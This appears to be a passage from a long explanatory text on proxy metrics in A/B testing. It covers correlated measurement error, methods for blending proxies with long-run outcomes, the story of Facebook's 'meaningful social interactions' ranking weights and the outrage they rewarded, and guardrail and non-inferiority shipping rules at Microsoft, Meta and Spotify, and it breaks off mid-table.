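Past experiments largely avoid the free-time problem, because random assignment gives both groups about the same share of busy people. The company plots each experiment as a point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the north star on the other, and fits a line. For the line to be useful, the next experiment must resemble the earlier ones, and any effect on the north star that bypasses the proxy must be unrelated to the size of the effect on the proxy.

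But in any single test, one group will by chance contain slightly more enthusiasts, who both click more and stay longer, so the test misstates both effects in the same direction. Even if no change in the archive had any effect, the two measured effects would rise and fall together. This is correlated measurement error:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

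The error term shrinks when each test has more users, but not when the company adds more tests. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses clicks and purchases to illustrate the danger. People who click more also buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Suppose the true covariance is −1 and the error covariance is 4 divided by the number of users in each group, in millions. With 2 million users per group, the measured covariance is −1 + 2 = +1, so clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. With 8 million, it is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and clicks look like a bad proxy.

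Netflix's data show a milder distortion. Bibaut and colleagues plotted effects on a short-term metric against effects on a long-term one for 96 comparisons. When they cut each experiment down to one million members, the line was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Estimating the error covariance from individual users' data and subtracting it reduced the bias by about 63%. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the proxy on one half and the north star on the other, because the random errors in the two halves are independent.

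A more accurate estimate does not always help a company choose among proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example where proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error recovers the true values, but it narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 while the uncertainty from running few experiments stays the same. The company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably.

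In 262 experiments at Zalando, the online fashion retailer, Provenzano found that among 69 candidate proxies, those with more shared error also tended to track the north star better. In simulations built from this archive, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulations, the uncorrected method fell to 60%. In Bibaut and colleagues' clickbait case, leaving the error in would favor the wrong proxy, so a company has to check its own archive before deciding whether to correct for it. The deeper difficulty at Zalando was noise in the north star, which was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects was real.

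A company can also estimate, without modeling, how much it would have gained by deciding all its past tests with a given rule. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this for 123 tests at Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. They used some of each test's users to choose the winning version and the rest to measure its effect on the north star, so that luck in choosing the winner would not inflate the measured gain. Using the same users for both steps can greatly overstate a method's gains. When Provenzano did this, the apparent reward from the uncorrected ranking more than doubled.

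Hartog and colleagues predict the effect of each new DoorDash test on day 55 using only the earlier experiments whose effects over the first 20 days were most similar. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 checks, the closest experiments followed a significantly different pattern from the rest, which is evidence against fitting one formula to all of a company's past experiments.

### Sensitivity against agreement

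Zito and colleagues studied how a metric's sensitivity trades off against its agreement with the north star. They compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google, where the north star was daily active users. Metrics that moved more often generally agreed less with the long-run result. Daily active users measured early agreed best and moved least.

Google's staff then combined metrics into weighted averages and searched for weights where any further gain in sensitivity would reduce agreement, and vice versa. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto front. The mathematics doesn't determine which point on the front to use, so the staff also drew on their knowledge of the product to choose one.

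Zito and colleagues tested the resulting proxy on more than 500 experiments from the next six months. It moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the early reading of daily users. When long-run daily users had changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the early reading. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction in this set, and did so in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

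These agreement rates cover only experiments in which the north star eventually changed significantly, but a company most needs a proxy when the north star doesn't. To illustrate their scoring method, Zito and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, and the proxy moved significantly in 409 of them. The score excludes 296 of those because the north star showed no significant change. In their real data, the north star did rise on average in such cases when the proxy was positive. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since both metrics were measured on the same users. Zito and colleagues recommend checking launches with long-running holdouts, and Google refits the proxy every five or six months.

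The search also found metrics that tracked the north star but were too narrow to include in the proxy. Google added these to its machine-learning systems, which led to several launches that improved the long-term experience. Adding them also meant that the models could now learn to raise these metrics directly.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and agreement in one number, the correlation between a proxy's measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

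proxy quality = r / √(1 + error variance / variance of true effects)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, and both variances are the proxy's. A proxy with r = 0.9 and an error variance eight times the variance of its true effects has a quality of 0.9/3 = 0.30. A second proxy, with r = 0.5 and an error variance one quarter of the variance of its true effects, has a quality of 0.45. With 16 times as many users, the error variances fall to a sixteenth and the qualities become 0.73 and 0.50, so which proxy is better depends on the size of the test.

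Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore let the weights in their combined proxy change with the size of the test. They evaluated it on 307 Google experiments, always scoring it on experiments they hadn't used to fit it. The proxy score in the table is the number of agreements minus the number of contradictions, divided by the number of experiments in which the north star metric moved significantly.

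| Metric | Share of tests in which it moved | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, weights depend on test size | 18.1% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combined, fixed weights | 18.2% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Single metric 1 | 6.2% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Single metric 2 | 36.8% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Single metric 3 | 16.6% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even the highest proxy quality is only 0.30. In the model, with effects centered on zero, a proxy has the same sign as the true long-run effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, which is about 60% at that quality, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the errors would involve effects too small to matter, but a team that decides what to ship from a proxy's sign alone will often be wrong.

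### Blending a proxy with the north star

A company often has both numbers at the end of a test, a sensitive proxy and a noisy north star. Chou's rule says how much weight to give each. The company calculates

blend = a × measured effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × measured effect on the north star

and launches the change if the blend is more than z standard errors above zero. Chou chooses a to maximize the average true gain in the north star per test, counting a rejected change as zero. The derivation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero.

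For any value of a, let C be the covariance between the blend and the true effect on the north star. Let T be the variance of the blend that comes from true effects, and E the variance that comes from chance.

1. By ordinary regression, a blend of size b predicts a true gain of b × C/(T + E).
2. Averaging this over all blends that clear the bar gives an expected gain per test proportional to C/√(T + E) × exp(−z²E / 2(T + E)). The exponential is a penalty for noise, because a noisy blend has a higher bar to clear.
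3. When E is small compared with T, this is very close to C/√(T + (1 + z²)E). A stricter bar therefore has the same effect as noisier data.
4. The weights that maximize this expression are proportional to (Σ + (1 + z²)2Ω/n)⁻¹Γ. Σ holds the variances and covariance of the true effects, Ω holds those of individual users' behavior, and n is the number of users per group. Γ holds the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the north star. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1.

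In Chou's simulation, true effects have a variance of 1 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star, with a covariance of 0.08. Individual users' behavior has variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8. With z = 1.645, the factor 2(1 + z²) is 7.41. Writing k for 7.41/n and solving the two equations gives weights in these proportions:

proxy: k(16 × 0.08 − 8 × 0.01) = 1.2k

north star: (1 × 0.01 − 0.08²) + k(25 × 0.01 − 8 × 0.08) = 0.0036 − 0.39k

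The proxy's weight is therefore 1.2k / (0.0036 + 0.81k), or about 8.89 / (0.0036n + 6.00).

| Users per group | Weight on the proxy | Weight after rescaling both metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 56% |

The last column matters because the typical true effect is ten times as large on the proxy as on the north star. Measured in typical effects, the proxy still makes up slightly more than half of the blend at 20,000 users. Below about 800 users per group, the formula would give the north star a negative weight, so the company would use the proxy alone.

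The simulation also shows why a larger test can make relying on a proxy riskier. Chou's values imply that, with 1,000 users per group, a company judging by the proxy alone would launch about 28% of changes that have no effect on the north star. With 20,000 users per group, it would launch about 45%. The larger test is better at detecting real gains in the proxy, including gains that don't improve the north star. With the blend, such launches become rarer in large tests because the weight shifts to the north star.

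Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with 50 variants, using plays as the north star metric and clicks as the proxy. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of variants and plays in about 25%. At the median size of 5 million members per group, the best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight. Below about 2 million it used only clicks, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90% of the weight. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size observed. This follows from the model, since a single metric is a blend with a weight of 0 or 1. More surprisingly, clicks alone beat plays alone even in the largest tests. But plays are also a short-run measure of engagement, so the rule doesn't test whether more plays are good for the company in the long run.

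### What the industry agrees on

In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the closest thing there is to an industry consensus on these methods. It came from a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities spent eight hours discussing and revising propositions that the organizers had drafted.

The participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, apart from special cases such as changes to content quality or prices. They found it hard to improve on the early reading of the outcome. However, they mostly judged this by whether it led to the same decisions, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. They also preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones, because managers want to know why a number moved and lose trust in an index when nobody can explain it.

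Most participants would rather learn a surrogate from experiments than from users' histories, but few platforms have enough long experiments. A formula with ten components needs at least ten long experiments. Those that exist are also unrepresentative, because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, and especially when it is obviously bad. As a result, companies know more about how the effects of good changes develop than about how the effects of harmful ones do. The participants' firmest advice was to run at least a few long experiments and check the surrogate against them.

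A surrogate can fail even after passing every check. Suppose a team sends notifications every seven days to raise 7-day engagement, and in past experiments each 1% rise in activity on day 7 came with a 0.5% rise on day 60. If the notifications raise activity on day 7 by 4%, that ratio predicts a 2% gain on day 60. But the earlier changes made people want to come back, while the notifications only remind them to open the app on the day the company measures. The notifications go out on days 56 and 63, so activity on day 60 may not rise. More users or better corrections for noise wouldn't fix the prediction, because the rise on day 7 is real.

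The participants' remedy was to use a surrogate only for the kind of experiment it was derived from. A formula learned from notification tests can mislead a team changing a ranking algorithm, and it can become outdated even for notifications as teams change what they send. At least one participant thought broader decision metrics could work across different kinds of experiments.

Fifteen of the paper's 25 authors list a company as an affiliation, and some of the others used to work at platforms. They know these systems well, and their employers lose money when predictions are wrong, so their practical advice should be taken seriously. Their claim that reversals are rare is harder to assess, because companies decide which tests run for months and which results to publish, and the paper says that systematic public evidence is scarce. Part of the evidence it cites is the Netflix study with the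 95% agreement, which shares two authors with the workshop paper.

The long-run outcomes in all this work, such as daily users, retention and revenue, also measure the company's success. StubHub would have had no reason to stop showing its fee late in the purchase, even with a perfect forecast of retention.

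## How Facebook turned a metric into a ranking formula

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would reorganize its News Feed to favor contact with people users care about, which it measured with a metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. By April 2019, publishers and political parties had told the company that the new formula rewarded outrage, and some of its data scientists agreed. Facebook kept giving points for angry reactions until September 2020.

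Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Redacted copies then reached the press. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that a lab at Harvard received more than 800 of the documents, in roughly 20,000 images, and that the public has been able to search them since October 2023. Some are launch announcements, which record decisions, while others are comment threads, which may record only one employee's opinion. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published a batch of the files but withheld two notes from the series that explains MSI. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, complained at the time that reporters were building long articles on "one slide title and two quotes",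 according to the journalist Mathew Ingram.

### Adding up predicted actions

The basic method is not secret. In a post on its engineering blog, Facebook (2021) describes what happens when someone opens the app. The system gathers the posts that the person's friends, groups and pages have made since the last visit, along with some older ones the person missed. A simple model cuts the list to about 500. For each of these, larger models predict the probability that this person will like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

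score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, and a last step varies the order so that, for example, people don't get several videos in a row.

The models learn the probabilities from past behavior, but people have to choose the weights. Facebook guides that choice with surveys that ask users which interactions they find meaningful and which posts are worth their time. The weights can also vary from person to person, since some people express themselves more through likes than comments.

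Facebook considers it an advantage that actions a person rarely takes add little to the score under this formula, because their probability is close to zero. A large weight can cancel that advantage. If a comment has 30 times the weight of a like, a 1% chance of a comment adds as much to the score as a 30% chance of a like.

Meta still uses this method. Its *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a video-ranking formula with several goals and "tunable weights" that balance social interaction against video engagement.

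### What a comment was worth

The MSI weights for the first half of 2018 appear in an internal note dated December 21, 2017. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, but the two accounts disagree about replies to event invitations. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

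Whether a comment counted as "significant" depended mostly on its length. It had to contain at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify and "Congratulations!" would not.

Suppose two posts each reach 1,000 people. Post A is pleasant and draws mostly likes. Post B starts an argument.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 10 |
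| Significant comments | 2 | 10 |
| Points with the 2018 weights | 160 | 370 |
| Points if angry reactions earn 0 | 160 | 320 |
| Points if comments earn 5 | 110 | 120 |
| Points if comments earn 5 and angry reactions 0 | 110 | 70 |

Post B gets 300 of its 370 points from ten comments. The angry reactions later attracted most of the publicity, but without their points B would still score twice as much as A. A would then rank higher only if each comment were worth fewer than 10 points.

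The closeness multipliers could have made more difference. If everyone who responded to B was a stranger and everyone who responded to A was a friend whose actions count in full, B would fall to 111 points and A would rank higher. But the multipliers don't have this effect when the argument is among friends.

These points come from the metric, which scores what people have already done, while the ranking formula uses the probabilities of what they will do. If its predictions match the rates in the table, A scores 0.16 for each viewer and B scores 0.37, so the formula ranks them in the same order as the metric. The live formula must have been more complicated, because *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average post had a score of a few hundred. The article does report the same five-to-one ratio between reactions and likes in the ranking algorithm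 itself.

### Setting the weights in a month

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. Posts that people wrote themselves, such as news of a new job or a pet's death, had been declining for years. Employees feared that users would eventually leave. They "never really figured out why metrics declined", one data scientist wrote in 2020, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

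Hagey and Horwitz call this the less publicized motive for the change. In public, Zuckerberg cited research that found watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. An employee combined the two motives in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But each motive requires a different test of success. More comments would show that the decline had stopped, but Facebook would need a separate measure of well-being to show that people were better off.

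In November 2017, the News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal and had a little over a month to set the weights before the end of the year. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. A plain reshare ended up worth five likes, even though many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

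The team also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflect how well comments keep people posting, which is useful to a company short of original posts. But people may post again whether a reply pleased or infuriated them. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited, since the note does not mention asking people about what the posts and comments said.

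Facebook also used weights to promote its own products. Merrill and Oremus found a pattern of very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could be weighted by a factor of up to 600, which, according to an internal document, was partly why several low-quality videos spread rapidly. Facebook cut the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

The company replied that "a significant amount" of internal and external research went into MSI, and that before launch it tested the new weights at three different strengths on some of its users. A spokeswoman also told Metz that the new formula was not a "sea change", because earlier versions already used likes, comments and shares. Such tests can measure how readers respond to a different selection of posts, but not how publishers and politicians will change what they post, because they have little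 reason to change it while only a small share of users have the new formula.

One employee did foresee that giving emoji reactions extra weight could favor controversial content. When Facebook introduced the reactions in February 2016, *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed* (Krug, 2016) explained that the company would initially treat each one as a like. In 2017 Facebook made them worth five likes each, while telling the news site Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes". Late that year, the employee asked colleagues whether this would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (quoted from a screenshot in Nieman Lab, 2021), and one answered, "It's possible."

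### Publishers and parties adapt

Facebook told publishers about the new incentive in its announcement of January 11, 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, warned in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, while those that started conversations would lose less. He also promised to keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore.

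The change worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. (Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a 2019 note that Metz saw credits MSI with more time spent in the News Feed.) But Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many thought their feeds had become worse, an early sign of proxy divergence within months of launch.

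Facebook reacted faster when the metric hurt growth. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India and thought that recommending more videos would make up for the loss. By the end of September, the company was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries.

That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. One titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, or 144,000 if they were all between strangers. BuzzFeed had trouble getting attention for its news videos and articles about animals. Peretti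 wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in changing the formula, but Facebook soon found evidence of its own. A research memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the posts containing them attracted more negative comments. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story could attract both. But the explanation makes little difference to a publisher choosing what to write. The memo warned that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits" at their readers' expense.

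The parties' complaints appear in an internal report of April 1, 2019. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties that campaign negatively have a reason to blame someone else for it, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Still, the complaints are more credible because the parties were describing a tactic they used themselves and said they disliked.

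### Downstream MSI and the fixes that stalled

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on a component of the formula called *downstream MSI*. This component moved a post up someone's feed if the system predicted that other people would comment on or share it after it passed down a chain of reshares.

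This downstream value can add more to a post's score than your own likely actions. Suppose there is a 2% chance that you will share Post B, and a typical share leads to ten significant comments among your friends and theirs. The expected downstream value is 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points, about 16 times the 0.37 points from your own likely actions. The post then ranks higher in your feed mainly because of predicted comments that you will probably never read.

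Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for posts about civic issues and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo about the meeting in April, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want a broad launch if it reduced engagement too much: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

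That condition made the fix very hard to approve. Facebook used MSI to rank posts, judge launches and set teams' goals. If a fix replaces Post B with Post A, the points fall from 370 to 160, a loss of 57%, whether the missing comments were friendly or vicious. A team could meet the condition only by making a change that barely affected the interactions it wanted to reduce, or by persuading the company to redefine MSI.

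By then, the metric's value to the business was also in doubt. In early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that improving the ranking of public content would work better. More than a year later, a drop in MSI could still block a launch.

The civic and health exception also had a practical weakness: it covered only posts that Facebook's software recognized as being about those topics. An undated internal announcement, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, says that the software missed many such posts in countries at risk of violence. It describes a one-month test of three changes in most of the countries at highest risk, excluding the US. One removed the downstream value of shares for all posts, another slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third demoted reshares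 of reshares. The team planned to judge the changes by their effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". It is reasonable to measure how a safety change affects the old metric, but that doesn't justify rejecting the change over any material loss.

Facebook rejected the accusation that it ignored inconvenient research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that some proposed fixes have trade-offs that outweigh their benefits. He was surely right about that in general, but the documents show that when Facebook weighed the trade-off in this case, it counted lost interactions as a drawback regardless of their quality.

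In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news then became less prominent.

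### How anger lost its points

The weight on angry reactions took almost three years to reach zero. Merrill and Oremus describe most of the steps:

| Date | What staff had said or found | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | An employee asks whether five points per reaction will favor controversy | Keeps the weight at 5 |
| 2018 | Surveys and publishers report a worse feed | Cuts all reactions to 4 |
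| April 2019 | Staff are collecting evidence that politicians exploit angry reactions | Introduces a demotion for posts with a disproportionate number of them |
| July to late 2019 | Staff propose lower weights, or none, for reactions common on toxic posts | Keeps all reactions at 4 |
| Early 2020 | Research finds that people dislike getting angry reactions on their own posts | Cuts all reactions to 1.5 |
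| September 2020 | Staff have proposed zero points for anger since July | Cuts angry reactions to 0 and raises "love" to 2 |

The 2018 row lists that year's events without implying that the complaints caused the cut. By 2019 the evidence was stronger. Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

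The 2019 proposals would have been technically easy, but executives had to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Facebook rejected a worldwide change at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". But equal weights also reflected a judgment about emotions, because Facebook was treating anger at a post as a reason to show people more posts like it, even though Zuckerberg had told a user to click the angry face to express dislike.

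Demoting individual bad posts was an unreliable alternative. In 2019, a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a post by halving its score, which would leave a billion-point post with 500 million. Halving can fail at ordinary scores too, since Post B would drop from 370 points to 185 and still beat Post A.

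Public relations influenced the final number. The employees who wrote the July 2020 proposal asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable", and settled on zero. Along with introducing the new reaction weights, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and were a common way to game the system.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that people got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. That may be true of the angry reaction, though Facebook changed other weights at the same time. Cutting the points for comments or removing downstream MSI everywhere might still have reduced activity, because those parts counted for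 far more in the formula.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company continually updates the formula in response to research and user feedback. The weights did change in 2018 and twice in 2020, but a known problem could survive several updates.

### Whether the formula made Facebook angrier

Facebook gave the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions five points each. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* cites this in objecting to the headline "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", which gives the impression that Facebook preferred anger to happier responses. Techdirt wrongly states, however, that Facebook cut only the angry reaction to four points in 2018, when it cut all five. Angry was the least used reaction. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. With equal weights, "love" contributed about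 26 times as many points as anger across the site. Anger could still decide the ranking of political posts, where it was concentrated.

Merrill and Oremus infer that Facebook "systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform" for three years. The documents they cite establish the weights and show that angry reactions were more common on bad posts, but they don't show how much less of this material people would have seen with other weights between 2017 and 2020. Hagey and Horwitz go further and describe the whole platform as getting angrier. They mention that insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, but the clashes could explain much of that increase. Newspapers also had a stake in the story, because the change had cut many publishers' traffic.

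Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that no ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good reply to anyone who blames MSI for political polarization, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the staff's memos that publishers and parties posted more negative material because the formula rewarded it.

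Independent research gives that claim some indirect support. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that rewarding comments and reactions could increase both ideological segregation and low-quality information, because polarized political language attracts more engagement. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed between 2012 and 2023. They conclude that the 2018 change sharply raised the share of political content by making other posts less visible, which would fit Peretti's complaint about animals and self-care. But their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed in people's feeds, so they could not observe visibility directly.

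By keeping some users on the old formula, Facebook could have measured more of the effect, but not all of it. A Polish party writes the same posts for everyone. If it makes them more negative to suit the new formula, users on the old formula see those posts too, so comparing the two groups would understate the harm.

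## Guardrail metrics and the rules for shipping a change

Zuckerberg's condition for limiting downstream MSI, that it must not reduce engagement much, worked like a guardrail on engagement. Companies more often use guardrails to keep a team that is optimizing one metric from harming others. A team that wants more clicks might have to show that its change doesn't slow the app, cause crashes or reduce revenue.

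Microsoft experiments have two classes of metric besides decision metrics and guardrails, according to Dmitriev and colleagues. Data-quality metrics show whether the experiment ran correctly. Local and diagnostic metrics, such as clicks on one part of a page, help explain why a decision metric moved. At Bing and MSN, page loading time is usually a guardrail. Almost every new feature slows a page slightly, so Microsoft accepts small delays and generally forbids large ones. Someone has to set the threshold between the two, which is called the guardrail's margin.

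### Showing that a change does little harm

Let δ be the true effect of a change on a metric, with an increase counted as good. The test for a success metric, called a superiority test, starts from the hypothesis that the change doesn't help and looks for evidence against it:

success metric: H₀: δ ≤ 0 against H₁: δ > 0

The test for a guardrail, called a non-inferiority test, starts from the hypothesis that the change does unacceptable harm. If m is the margin,

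guardrail metric: H₀: δ ≤ −m against H₁: δ > −m

In both cases the team has to produce the evidence. For the guardrail test, an analyst can draw a confidence interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimated effect. The change passes if the whole interval lies above −m, as Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) explains.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), a paper from Meta by Alcain, Kang and colleagues, reports that most experimentation platforms still pass a change that isn't supposed to move any metric, such as a software upgrade, if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. But such an interval only means that the test found no significant effect. As Halsey points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025), a standard significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

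In one MSN test, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. A change of that size matters to a site like MSN, but the confidence interval extended about 5% in each direction. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 7.8%, so it would probably have missed a true loss of 4%.

The three invented tests below show how badly the zero rule can go wrong. The margin is 1%.

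| Size of test | Estimated effect | Standard error | Does the interval contain zero? | Does the change pass the non-inferiority test? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2% | 2.5% | Yes | No | 2.3% |
| Medium | 0% | 0.4% | Yes | Yes | 0.16% |
| Very large | −0.1% | 0.04% | No | Yes | 0.10% |

Under the zero rule, the company would ship the change that probably worsens the guardrail metric by 2% and block the one that worsens it by about 0.1%. The rule also gives a team that expects its change to do harm a reason to run a small test, which is less likely to detect the harm.

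The last column is Alcain and colleagues' proposed replacement for the zero rule. The expected loss is the probability that the change lowered the metric, multiplied by the average size of the drop if it did. With an estimate e, a standard error s and no prior assumptions about the effect,

expected loss = s × φ(e/s) − e × Φ(−e/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. An estimate of exactly zero has an expected loss of 0.4 standard errors, so a noisier test makes a change harder to approve.

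Alcain and colleagues tried this on 17 past launches that an expert committee had already judged. Blocking any change with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 17 decisions. When they tested each launch against a threshold set from the other 16, the rule matched all 14 approvals and two of the three rejections. Blocking changes that were at least 80% likely to be harmful worked equally well, because the tests had similar standard errors. The rule can evidently reproduce the committee's decisions, but nobody has an independent record of which launches did harm.

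### Spotify's rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule behind the shipping recommendations on Spotify's experimentation platform. A change should ship only if:

1. at least one success metric has significantly improved;
2. every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
3. no success, guardrail or deterioration metric has significantly worsened;
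4. no data-quality test has found a significant fault in the experiment.

A change passes a deterioration test unless there is evidence of harm (H₀: δ ≥ 0 against H₁: δ < 0). Spotify runs this test on its deterioration metrics and also on its success and guardrail metrics. In one example, the success metric is minutes of music played, podcast minutes are a guardrail so that music doesn't grow at their expense, and the share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric. In a very large experiment, a change that lowers podcast listening by 0.3% can pass a guardrail with a 1% margin and still fail the deterioration test.

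The data-quality tests include a check that the groups have the planned sizes. StubHub's test failed this check, and so did an MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe. Microsoft increased the number of slides at the top of the home page from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. The group with more slides also had fewer users than expected. The software for removing bots had removed some people because they clicked through so many slides. After Microsoft adjusted the software, the same experiment showed a big rise in engagement.

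Only one success metric has to improve, so each additional one gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. With five independent success metrics, each tested at the 5% level, a useless change will appear to improve at least one of them 23% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the significance level by the number of success metrics. It doesn't do this for guardrails, because a harmful change has to pass all of them.

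Each added guardrail gives a good change another chance to fail. Suppose a change harms nothing, and each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming this. All five would confirm it with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the company would hold back about two out of three harmless changes. With ten guardrails, only 11% would pass.

Spotify remedies this by giving each test more power, a higher chance of passing a change that should pass. Let S, G and Q be the numbers of success metrics, guardrails and quality tests, and D the number of metrics that Spotify tests only for deterioration. The company chooses a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β for the decision as a whole, and a total false alarm rate α₋ for the deterioration and quality tests.

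| Type of test | Significance level of each test | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | α/S | 1 − β* |
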